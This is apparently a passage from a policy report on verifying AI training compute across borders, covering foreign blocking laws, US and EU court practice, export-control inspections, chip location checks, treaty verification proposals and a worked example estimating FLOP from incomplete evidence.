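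The Commission completed the case anyway, approving the takeover on November 3 with conditions that will last ten years. The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com's takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026) reports that the Commission found JD.com had received Chinese subsidies through cheap financing, tax incentives and grants. The public account doesn't explain how the Commission established that JD.com had received cheap financing, or whether any Chinese bank answered. Experts in China quoted in Liu's *EU's approval of JD.com-Ceconomy acquisition shows dialogue works* (2026) took the approval as evidence that China and the EU could settle such disputes through dialogue.

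JD.com wanted something from the Commission, so it had reason to offer what it could and accept conditions. A developer whose model is already on sale has less to gain from an investigation into its compute figure and may prefer delay.

Neither announcement covers the AI Act. If the AI Office asked a developer in Beijing for training logs today, the developer could cite Article 36 for any logs stored in China but would have no order under Decree 835 to rely on. It could try to get one, because Article 6 lets companies suggest that the ministry examine a foreign measure. Morrison Foerster names AI technology as an example of the sensitive sectors that Chinese regulators have focused on.

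### How American courts treat a foreign ban

American courts have dealt with this problem for decades. In August 1980 a light aircraft built by the French state-owned company Aérospatiale crashed in Iowa and injured two people. They sued and asked for design and safety documents held in France. Aérospatiale replied that Law 68-678 made it a crime to send the documents and that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, the treaty for requests for evidence between courts.

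The US Supreme Court rejected both arguments in 1987. All nine justices agreed that the convention was optional. By five votes to four, the court also refused to require litigants to try it first. In a footnote, the court called it well settled that a blocking statute does not take away an American court's power to order a party to produce evidence, even if producing it would violate the statute.

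A judge must still take the other country into account. The majority pointed to five factors from a draft of the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law. They are the usual starting point for weighing comity. For a training log in China, they might work out like this:

| Factor | Favors the investigator | Favors the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the records | The case depends on utilization, and only the log shows it | Chip-hour bills already settle the question |
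| Specificity of the request | One model, named jobs, four columns | "All documents relating to training" |
| Origin of the information | Staff in San Francisco ran the job remotely | Engineers in Hangzhou created the log there |
| Other ways to get it | The operator has wiped its machines | A copy is in Singapore |
| Interests of the two states | The model is on sale in the US under a safety law | A Chinese ministry has blocked this investigation by name |

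Many courts also consider how much hardship compliance would cause and whether the company has acted in good faith. A California state appeals court followed *Aérospatiale* in 2002, so the state's Attorney General would face much the same analysis.

A developer that cites foreign law to resist disclosure usually loses in US courts. In 1992 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld fines of $10,000 a day against a Chinese state-owned company that had cited China's secrecy law. The three Chinese banks discussed earlier lost in Washington, D.C., in 2019, even after the court weighed China's interests. In 2022 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered an engineering firm to ship 24 computers from China for inspection. The firm, which was accused of using unlicensed software, had objected under China's personal-information law.

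There seems to be no reliable figure for how often American courts refuse to order disclosure that foreign law forbids. In a 2015 article, the lawyer Geoffrey Sant counted cases in which American courts had ordered someone to break foreign law, and found that more than half dated from the previous five years. That shows the practice was growing, but his count did not include refusals. Unpublished orders and settlements would also distort any refusal rate. The Geopolitechs article on Nuctech concludes, without a count, that American judges overwhelmingly put the American interest first.

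U.S. courts do sometimes refuse to order disclosure that foreign law forbids. In 2011, two judges in the same Manhattan court dealt with nearly identical requests for Chinese banks' records about sellers of counterfeit goods. One ordered Bank of China to produce the records for Gucci, while the other told Tiffany to try the Hague Convention first. So neither a developer's lawyers nor an investigator can be certain how a court will rule.

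A ministry's announcement would help the developer, though perhaps not by much. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that a foreign government's statement about its own law deserves respectful consideration but does not bind an American court. The case concerned Chinese makers of vitamin C who had fixed prices. Three years later an appeals court concluded that Chinese law had required them to do so and ordered the case dismissed on grounds of comity, undoing a judgment of about $147 million. Comity can therefore defeat a claim when the court is convinced that foreign law left the defendant no choice. But that ruling was about liability, and courts have been less generous to companies that only want to withhold documents.

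### Foreign law as an excuse in Europe

The European courts start from the stricter principle that a company choosing to do business in the EU cannot rely on another state's law to justify breaking EU law. Mei traces this principle to the 2024 Nuctech order and adds that EU law has no general defence for a company that a foreign government compels to break it.

The practice is older in trade cases. In investigations into subsidized Chinese paper, solar panels, steel and glass fibre, banks withheld loan files, citing Chinese secrecy rules. The Commission went ahead without the files, and when companies sued, the EU courts largely backed it, according to Geopolitechs.

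The Nuctech rulings so far do not settle what effect a formal ban would have because, as Simmons & Simmons notes, the evidence had not persuaded the courts that compliance would necessarily be a crime in China. Nuctech can now produce an official ban addressed to its own case, but that order came a month after the General Court heard the main case on April 14, when Decree 835 was one day old. If the judgment deals only with the record as it stood at the hearing, the question will remain open.

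EU law does not treat conflicting foreign laws uniformly. The e-Evidence Regulation requires courts to weigh them, but the AI Act has no such procedure for information requests. The AI Office could take a foreign ban on disclosure into account when setting a proportionate fine or deciding whether to ask for something else.

### The argument from sovereignty

Beijing has a serious objection to the Commission's methods. The Commission would need the Chinese state's approval to search for files in China, but it can obtain them without that approval by demanding them under threat of fines.

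Suppose the countries were reversed, and China adopted a compute threshold and demanded that an American developer with a sales office in Shanghai send it the training logs from a cluster in Virginia. The logs would reveal how efficiently the company trains its models and how long its best one took to train. The US government would almost certainly forbid the disclosure, and few Europeans would call that obstruction.

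Europe and the United States have passed similar laws on commercial matters. Britain passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act in 1980, after American antitrust cases against foreign companies. It lets a minister forbid people in Britain from sending commercial documents to foreign courts and authorities. Since 1996 the EU has barred its companies from complying with certain American sanctions laws, with an exemption procedure similar to China's. In 2012 Congress authorized the transportation secretary to ban American airlines from taking part in the EU's emissions-trading scheme, which required them to report and pay for emissions, including those over the Atlantic.

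American resistance to foreign regulation continues. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy European or British rules could break American law. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner most associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. China's Decree 835 also includes visa bans for people who help enforce a foreign law. A Chinese justice official said the decree had drawn on other countries' use of prohibition orders, according to the question-and-answer text in CISTEC's *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026).

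China's case is weaker because it offers no workable alternative to direct demands. Blocked regulators are usually told to go through official channels, but the Commission has no such channel to China for checking a compute figure. The decree mentions consultations between authorities but does not require them. If every direct demand is also improper, a developer can prevent the Commission from checking its figure by keeping the logs in Hangzhou. China's objection is much stronger against sweeping demands, like those it says Brussels made of its banks, than against a request for one log about a model on sale in Europe.

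### Narrowing the conflict

The investigator should first ask the developer to prove that the prohibition exists. The investigator can write to ask for the relevant article, its official text, a list of the records it covers and where each is stored, and, if the developer relies on an announcement, an explanation of why it covers the request. A signed opinion from a lawyer in the host country is useful, especially if it discusses exceptions and cites cases in which the authorities have punished someone. The investigator should also ask who outside the country has already received the same records, because a developer that has sent its logs to a foreign auditor will find it harder to claim that it cannot disclose them.

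These answers often narrow the problem to a few files. If the only restriction is GDPR Article 48, removing user names may be enough. If it is Article 36 of the Chinese law, the investigator can ask for copies stored outside China. The investigator should send that request early, with a preservation letter. A company that moves its only foreign copy to Hangzhou after the first demand has created its own legal obstacle, and judges take that into account. In a 1958 case about a Swiss holding company, the US Supreme Court distinguished a party that had made real efforts to comply from one that had "deliberately courted legal impediments".

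If a ban covers the file, the developer should apply for permission. In France it can expect an opinion within a month. In Switzerland the competent federal department can authorize an act that Article 271 would otherwise punish. In China the developer may need two approvals, one under Article 36 and one under Decree 835. Article 36 does not specify which authority decides, and CMS had found no public example of how the decree's exemption works. The investigator should therefore ask for a copy of the application, proof of the date, and any reply, and set a deadline after which silence counts as a refusal for planning purposes.

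An application tells the ministry about the investigation and may prompt the order the investigator hoped to avoid, so it makes sense to collect everything available in Singapore, Johor and Dublin first. It also makes sense to review the developer's draft carefully, because a company that asks Beijing for permission to export "all technical data on our most advanced model" probably wants to be refused.

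A narrow request is easier to approve and to defend in court. Both times, the Chinese ministry's stated complaint was about extensive and unnecessary information. The log's four columns for time, step, tokens and chips are enough to check a compute figure. A competitor would want the learning rate, dataset names and loss (a measure of the model's errors), but these don't affect the FLOP count.

The developer can also send only every thousandth row, which reduces a run of 625,000 steps to 625 rows, or about 63 kilobytes at 100 bytes a row. That is enough to check the total number of tokens and the average speed, but not to identify every restart, since a crash that made the chips repeat 400 steps would appear only as a longer time gap between two rows. The investigator can then ask for all the rows around the longest gaps.

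A dishonest developer could alter a file while claiming only to redact it. Cryptographic hashes largely prevent this. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. On the day it receives the preservation letter, the developer computes one hash for each day of the unredacted log and sends the list. A 60-day run produces 60 hashes, and nobody can reconstruct the log from them. Months later, if the ministry permits it, the investigator picks three days at random and checks the unredacted files for those days against the hashes. A match proves that those files haven't changed since the letter arrived, though the developer could have falsified them before then. Given China's broad definition of data, a cautious developer might also want approval before sending the hashes.

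If no part of the log may leave the country, someone may still be able to read it there. In the 1958 case, the Swiss company proposed, with its government's approval, that a neutral expert inspect a bank's files in Switzerland and report which documents were relevant without breaching secrecy. The company also got permission to release many papers, and eventually produced more than 190,000 documents. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could order full production but should not have dismissed the company's case, because the company had tried in good faith to comply.

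For a compute log, the expert could take the investigator's script to Hangzhou, run it on the complete file and send back the total tokens, the chip-hours and a list of unexplained gaps. The expert, not the developer, should choose the files. The expert should also compare the chip-hours with any bills the investigator has obtained elsewhere, because without that comparison the result is little more reliable than the developer's spreadsheet.

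The expert also needs written approval from the host government before starting. In Switzerland, an unauthorized review for a foreign regulator could be an offence under Article 271. In China, an announcement like those in the Nuctech and JD.com cases would bar the expert, the translator and the developer's own IT staff from helping.

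## Inspecting a data center abroad: host consent, export licences and contracts

An expert who reads a log in Hangzhou with Beijing's approval is carrying out a small inspection abroad, and a larger inspection also needs the host government's consent. Officials from Brussels or Washington cannot enter a data center in Johor to count chips unless Malaysia agrees. An invitation from the operator may not be enough, because some countries, such as Switzerland, punish unauthorized official acts even when the company is willing.

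A visit mostly helps inspectors count the chips. They can compare serial numbers with shipping papers, read the power meters, question the engineers and copy files before anyone wipes the disks. They can learn much less about a training run that ended months earlier, because the chips keep no lasting count of the operations they performed.

Governments rarely let foreign inspectors in as a favor. In the two best-documented cases, the visiting state controlled something the host's companies wanted.

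### American inspectors and Chinese audit files

In 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the accounting firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed in the United States. China refused full access for two decades, citing secrecy and sovereignty. Under its rules, Chinese officials were to lead any on-site inspection.

The dispute escalated in 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut this to two years. In December 2021 the board formally declared that it could not fully inspect auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong,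 and American regulators then identified well over 100 companies for possible delisting.

China signed an agreement on August 26, 2022. The board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and it could see complete, unredacted files, keep what it needed, and interview anyone involved. Inspectors could view but not copy a few kinds of information, such as personal data. China's securities regulator described the deal differently, saying that the Americans would get documents through the Chinese authorities, whose officials would also take part in interviews. Both accounts can be true, and the ambiguity probably helped both governments to sign.

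More than 30 of the board's staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, from September to November 2022. They inspected two firms, KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and reviewed four audits by each. The board said the audits it chose included those of state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries, where China had refused access before. It found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. Such a deficiency means the auditor did not gather enough evidence for its opinion, but does not by itself mean the client's accounts were false. A year later the board fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in separate cases.

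The board withdrew its negative finding in December 2022 and had not reinstated it by late 2025. If China obstructs the board again, the board can reinstate the finding, which would restart the two-year clock.

This is somewhat encouraging for compute investigators, because China let foreign officials choose the files and read them unredacted on Chinese territory. But the inspectors read auditors' working papers in Hong Kong offices and did not visit the audited companies or log in to their computers. The nearest equivalent in a compute case would be inspecting the records of an accounting firm that had checked a developer's scheduler logs and kept copies. No law yet requires developers to hire a firm to do this.

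The pressure was also unusually strong. Roughly 260 Chinese companies were listed in New York in 2022, and all of them stood to lose if Beijing held out. Fining one developer over its compute figure would put far less pressure on Beijing. Even so, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would delist from New York. A developer with a small European business might likewise withdraw its model rather than open its logs.

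### End-use checks

BIS already inspects chips abroad through end-use checks, in which an official confirms that exported goods are at the declared location and are being used as the buyer declared. It completed more than 1,500 of these checks in fiscal year 2023, a record at the time, across every kind of controlled product. In 2025 it had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, one of whom covered both Southeast Asia and Australia.

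Under a 2004 understanding, China requires BIS to send its requests for checks to the Chinese commerce ministry, which arranges each visit and sends an official along. According to a 2023 report by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, BIS averaged about 55 checks a year in China between 2016 and 2021, compared with roughly 4,000 licenses a year. During the pandemic, the ministry stopped arranging visits for more than two years.

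BIS responded on October 7, 2022, with a policy that penalizes companies when their government prevents a check:

1. If the host government has prevented a check for 60 days after the request, BIS starts the process of putting the company on its Unverified List. Exporters then lose the license exceptions they could otherwise use for that company, and must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no license.
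2. If the government is still preventing the check 60 days after that listing, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Exporters then need a license for the goods that the listing covers, and BIS often refuses.

BIS added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List on the same day. The visits resumed, and in December BIS removed 25 Chinese parties after completing their checks. It also moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because the Russian government had not cooperated. Russian companies had already lost most legal access to American technology by then, so the threat gave their government little reason to cooperate.

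The two steps take at least 120 days. In that time, the 36,000-chip cluster in the Wall Street Journal's report on ByteDance could perform almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The policy is therefore better suited to locating hardware than to detecting a training run in progress.

Checking a random sample of machines can be enough. If an operator has secretly moved 25 of a cluster's 500 racks, an inspector who picks 60 at random has about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. This calculation fails if the host's escort chooses the racks, so the right to choose matters more to the inspector than an extra day on site.

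Inspectors also need to confirm that the chips are real. In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that people smuggling AI servers to China had set up thousands of dummy machines to satisfy inspectors. Inspectors can check for dummies by switching on some of the servers. Recent Nvidia data-center chips contain a secret key that can sign a message, and the signature shows that a particular genuine chip is in the machine.

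Even an honest count of the chips doesn't show what they were used for. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* concludes that nobody can feasibly control who uses exported chips, or for what. That brief concerns chips sold into China, where inspectors have the least access. In Malaysia, an officer can at least ask to see the customer contract, but neither the racks nor the contract will show whether a training run used 9 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

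### The export rule of November 2026

License applications can give officials information without a visit. BIS's interim final rule, in force since November 19, 2026, extends licensing to many of the clusters relevant to compute investigations.

The rule's main innovation is a license requirement based on who uses a data center. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to certain customers. These customers are companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking who will use the data center.

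A cluster of about 330 B200 chips, the threshold for "significant", would take about 440 days at 35% utilization to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that wanted to train a model above the European threshold in a few months would need several times as many chips as the rule allows without a license.

The license requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. Morrison Foerster explains that an operator needs a license if it later starts serving Chinese-headquartered customers above the threshold, even if it took no part in the original export. The rule also covers American chips in a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

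The one large exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or videos for users of shopping sites and social media. It suits ByteDance's business particularly well. The exception depends on what the customer does with the chips, but the chips that rank TikTok videos could also train a language model. An investigator should ask whether the operator has relied on the exception, and should seek an explanation if the operator told BIS that a cluster ranked videos but the developer's training records list the same cluster.

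Exporters now also need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Chips for Aolani's announced expansion in Malaysia would need a license because of their destination alone. Its chips for the Philippines, which is not on the list, would need one if they served ByteDance above the threshold.

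The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides applications for the data-center license case by case. It also warns that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. This threat goes further than the October 2022 policy, which punished a company for its government's refusal, because it could hurt every chip buyer in the country. It therefore gives host governments a reason to cooperate with BIS that they don't have with the AI Office.

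### What the rule can reveal about a training run

The rule requires ownership checks on customers. It also amends the record-keeping part of the export regulations, which generally requires companies to keep records of a transaction for five years and show them to BIS on request. The rule's summary doesn't mention any duty to admit inspectors, hire an auditor or measure how customers use the chips, but BIS could require any of these as a condition of an individual license.

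| What an investigator has to prove | What BIS may learn | What it will not learn from the license |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Type, quantity and destination | Whether they are still there, and how many worked on one job |
| Time | When an operator applies to supply a customer | When a run started and ended |
| Utilization | Nothing, because total processing performance rates the hardware at full speed | The share of that speed the run achieved |
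| Model | The customer's ultimate parent and its declared use of the chips | Which model the chips trained, if any |

An earlier BIS rule, issued in January 2026 for sales of certain chips to China, shows what an application might contain. Applicants must list remote users with headquarters or a parent in China or any of seven other places, according to the Federal Register. If BIS asks data centers in Johor for the same list, it will learn which developer is behind the affiliate on the lease. It took a newspaper investigation to establish that link for the Norwegian cluster.

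The reports on American companies may be just as useful. An American developer in Malaysia is exempt from the license requirement, but the exporter must still report. If those reports list quantities and sites, a US investigator will have an independent count of the chips to compare with the developer's figures.

The rule may also, as a side effect, make clusters easier to investigate. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. An operator that does this will have bills and meter readings that show those customers' use more clearly than if it moved all its customers around a shared pool of machines.

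None of this helps much in investigating past training runs. In early December the deadline for existing data centers was still more than two months away, so few files existed. For a run that finished in the summer of 2026, there is no application to consult unless the chips themselves needed a license when they were shipped.

### What industry and host governments object to

Operators complain first that the rules changed while they were already operating. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026, BIS issued guidance that bona fide operators did not have to stop their existing activities. The November rule then gave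 some of them 90 days to get a license. Lawyers expect arguments about the threshold and how to add up linked sites. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027.

The rulemaking process has also drawn criticism. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce also skipped the usual public comment before the rule took effect. Who drafted the rule may not matter to a court, but officials who did not draft its 132 pages may find it harder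 to answer the detailed questions that operators are now asking.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-center operators on November 18 to comply with the US rule on AI chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose from a dispute with the United States, which controls the supply of chips. But Johari also asked Washington that day to clarify what the rule means for data centers that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

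On December 1 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies but not similar restrictions on Chinese or other foreign ones. It is unclear how this fits the BIS rule, which concerns chips that arrive in Malaysia and who uses them. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Anwar instead describes a condition on where American companies may export chips they *make* there. His political position is clearer, and a foreign investigator who wants to visit a cluster that serves a Chinese developer would be asking for consent in the very area where he has rejected US restrictions.

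The same day, Johari complained that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the American rule because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that he asked Washington for the importers' names. A host government may therefore not know what is on its territory, even if it is willing to share that information. Malaysia can send officers into a building but doesn't know which buildings matter. The United States, which can't inspect them without Malaysia's consent, has some of the export records.

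Malaysia is already using its own powers to investigate Megaspeed. After the reports about the company, Malaysia's trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, and was working with customs to find out whether they had re-exported any chips (AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026)). Customs officers can open the server rooms without anyone's consent. If they record serial numbers, their report would be better evidence of the number of chips than anything a foreign regulator could gather remotely.

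### Access written into the contract

It is easier to get a company to agree to inspections when it wants something, such as a contract, a licence or permission to build, than after a dispute has begun.

European banking law has the most developed example. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank's contract for a critical cloud service must let the bank, its appointed auditor and its regulator enter and inspect the site and copy documents there. The act also lets EU supervisors inspect the most important cloud companies outside the EU if the inspection is necessary, the site is connected with services to European financial companies, the cloud company consents, and the host country's authority has been notified and has not objected. In November 2025, supervisors designated 19 companies for this oversight, including units of Amazon, Google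 and Microsoft.

A compute law could copy those conditions almost word for word. The AI Act has no similar conditions, and it does not give investigators of models a right of entry even in Europe. The banking rules are no substitute, because their purpose is to keep banks running when technology fails.

Without such a law, the investigator depends on whatever access the developer negotiated with the data center's operator. Large operators usually offer customers a report from an outside auditor instead of a visit, and the standard reports cover security and reliability. They would show that an operator protects its logs from tampering, but not what the logs contain. A developer that leases thousands of chips has enough bargaining power to get the right to conduct its own audit. If it has that right, the investigator can ask it to send an accountant to the operator's office with a list of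 jobs and dates to check. The accountant isn't a foreign official, but may still need a permit in some countries.

A useful inspection clause would name the regulator as well as the customer, bind any reseller between the customer and the operator, and require the operator to keep scheduler logs and power readings for longer than the law's deadline for reporting compute. It would also have to survive the end of the lease, because the right to inspect would otherwise lapse at about the time doubts arise about the reported compute.

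### Licenses and the Gulf deals

Export licenses can impose similar terms on companies that would not otherwise accept them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed a foreign data center to be approved in advance and then receive chips without a new license for each shipment. In return, the data center had to accept reporting duties and on-site reviews by American officials, and the US government would seek assurances from the host government. The bureau reorganized the program through another rule in January 2025 and has since rescinded most of that rule. The program is now more useful as a model for future terms than as a means of inspecting any particular data center.

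The American deals with the Gulf states follow the same bargain on a larger scale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", a phrase also used in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). At 35% utilization, 35,000 of these chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 38 days, so each approval is large enough to matter under all four compute laws.

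The governments have not published the detailed terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the reports give only the location of the chips or also the customers, hours of use and jobs run. The stated aim is to stop chips from being diverted to China. An investigator who asks how much compute an American developer used in Abu Dhabi would be using the reports for a different purpose, and the Emirati side would probably point that out.

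Some of the assurances are between companies. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two signed an assurance agreement developed with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. This gets around the limits of jurisdiction, because an arbitration clause can be enforced wherever the other company has assets. But only Microsoft can enforce it, and neither company would have a reason to complain if the false compute figure were Microsoft's own.

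### Data embassies

A host state can also agree to apply another country's law inside a data center. Estonia has kept backup copies of its government databases in Luxembourg, at a site called a data embassy. A 2017 treaty makes the rooms inviolable, much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's police may not enter without Estonia's permission.

Saudi Arabia proposed to extend the idea to commercial data centers. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published for comment in April 2025, describes three arrangements. A foreign government would use a "private hub" itself, under its own law. A company would run an "extended hub" under an agreement with the foreign government. In a "virtual hub", a Saudi operator's customers could place their data under the law of a designated foreign state, and Saudi Arabia would help carry out that state's court orders.

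Whether this helps a compute investigator depends on whose law applies. If an American developer trained a model in a virtual hub under US law, a Californian judge's order for the logs would no longer conflict with a Saudi rule, and Saudi authorities might help enforce it. If a Chinese developer trained one in an extended hub under Chinese law, the AI Office would have to deal with China's disclosure restrictions in Riyadh as well as in Hangzhou, and the Saudi police, who could otherwise have searched the building, might have promised not to enter.

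The Estonian treaty is a doubtful precedent for the commercial version. It is between two EU members that trust each other, and it protects one state's public records in a small space. A state that grants the same protection to a foreign company's chips gives up some of its power to investigate, including on behalf of foreign governments that ask for help. Regulators who expect to need that help should seek an exception for safety investigations before such a law is final, since the guest state will have little reason to offer one later.

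### Location checks built into chips

A chip can supply some evidence of where it is without any visit. A server at a known place sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

maximum distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 kilometers away over fiber. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds. Someone cheating can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless somebody has extracted its key.

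The method is good at showing that a chip is not in China but poor at showing which side of a nearby border it is on. Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is only about 25 kilometers from the center of Singapore. A signal makes the round trip in about a quarter of a millisecond, which is less than ordinary network delays. An investigator who needs to know which country's police can enter the building will still want its address.

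In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that works partly on this principle. Customers can install it to monitor their own chips, and it also reports power use and utilization to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. The utilization data is more useful for a compute case. If an operator in Malaysia has switched the service on, an American company may hold records of how hard the chips were working, and an American subpoena can reach the company. However, the utilization figure may only be the share of time the chips were busy.

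A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the idea in July 2025 and asked it to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors and has argued against building in remote controls, which hackers could exploit. A check that only measures delay is much less useful to an attacker than a remote off-switch, but a buyer in a third country has to trust the chipmaker about which of the two it is getting.

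### Inspection by treaty

States could settle the question of consent for good by agreeing to inspections in a treaty, as they have for nuclear material and chemical weapons. Three recent reports examine how such inspections might work for AI. All three assume that governments have agreed on rules worth verifying, and none is about checking one company's filing under a domestic law.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) make the most direct case for visits in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Many of the ideal technical tools, such as chips that can prove what they computed without revealing it, are not ready, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access, including data center inspections, can often take their place. Such access is intrusive, because an inspector who can confirm what a cluster did can usually also learn things the developer would prefer to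 keep secret.

To avoid relying on any one method, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, for work that uses thousands of high-end chips. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through protected channels for whistleblowers. A state that defeated the chip features would still have to get past the attached devices and keep every engineer quiet. They warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attack, and that the system needs safeguards against abuse.

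One technique from this field, repeating part of the training, would be valuable in an ordinary compute case. The developer hands over a log, two successive checkpoints and the data used between them. Inspectors then repeat that stretch of training on a secure cluster that both sides trust and check whether they arrive at the second checkpoint. Repeating a thousandth of a 60-day run on a cluster one hundredth the size would take six days. The match will only be approximate, because large training runs do not repeat exactly. If randomly chosen stretches all match, the developer has probably described the work honestly, and inspectors can calculate the compute from the number of steps. Repeating the training cannot reveal a second run that the developer left out of the log, so the proposals combine it with counting the chips and accounting for their time.

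*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more optimistic. It concludes that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology, even on cautious assumptions about trust. But the states would first have to invest heavily in developing and installing the equipment, so an investigator could not expect to use such a system next year.

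Arms control treaties have a mixed record on inspections abroad. The United States and Russia carried out 328 on-site inspections under the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, at sites far more sensitive than a rented cluster. The inspections stopped with the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed as relations broke down, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member state, and the host may cover equipment unrelated to the suspicion. No member had demanded one by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect. A right to inspect may deter cheating even if no one uses it, but states may also have held back because they feared the consequences of making an accusation.

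Inspections of that kind seem out of proportion to a disputed compute figure. Governments accept them to prevent attacks, while a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^25 has only broken a reporting rule. If the United States and China ever included compute limits in an agreement on dangerous AI, such inspections would be easier to justify, and regulators could ask to use some of the same equipment.

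A smaller agreement would not have to wait for any of this. Malaysia has asked for the names of chip importers, and the United States wants to know whether the chips are still there. The United States could provide the names in return for joint visits, led by Malaysian officers, to inspect racks picked at random on the day. The teams would need a list of serial numbers and a way to switch the servers on. They could count the chips reliably, but would still need to obtain logs to find out what the chips had done.

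## Reaching a finding when part of the evidence stays out of reach

Most investigators who follow a training run across borders won't get all of the logs. They still have to decide whether the model passed the threshold, or explain why they can't. A hypothetical case with three clusters shows how much they can conclude from incomplete evidence.

### A developer with three sites

A developer declares that it trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It sells the model in a state whose law applies at 10^26 FLOP and above.

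Site A is in the investigator's country, and its logs, bills and meter readings all support a figure of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Site B belongs to a foreign cloud company. Its bills cover 10,000 B200 chips for 30 days, and its scheduler log shows that all of them were used for this model, but the utilization readings and the developer's training log for that month no longer exist. A bank's filing shows that an affiliate of the developer leased 12,000 B200 chips for 60 days at Site C, which is also abroad. A blocking law forbids anyone to disclose more, so it isn't clear whether the chips at Site C were used for this model.

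Multiplying chips, peak speed (2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second), utilization and time gives these ranges:

| Site | Assumption | Low (FLOP) | High (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Proved from logs | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| B | 30% to 45% utilization | 1.75 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| C | Unused for this model, or used throughout at 45% | 0 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 6.8 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

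Site B's utilization can't settle whether the model passed the threshold, because even at 45% the first two sites total only 7.6 × 10^25. To pass it, the model needed at least another 2.4 to 3.3 × 10^25 from Site C, depending on Site B's utilization. At 35% utilization, the chips at Site C could have done that in 29 to 40 days of their 60-day lease.

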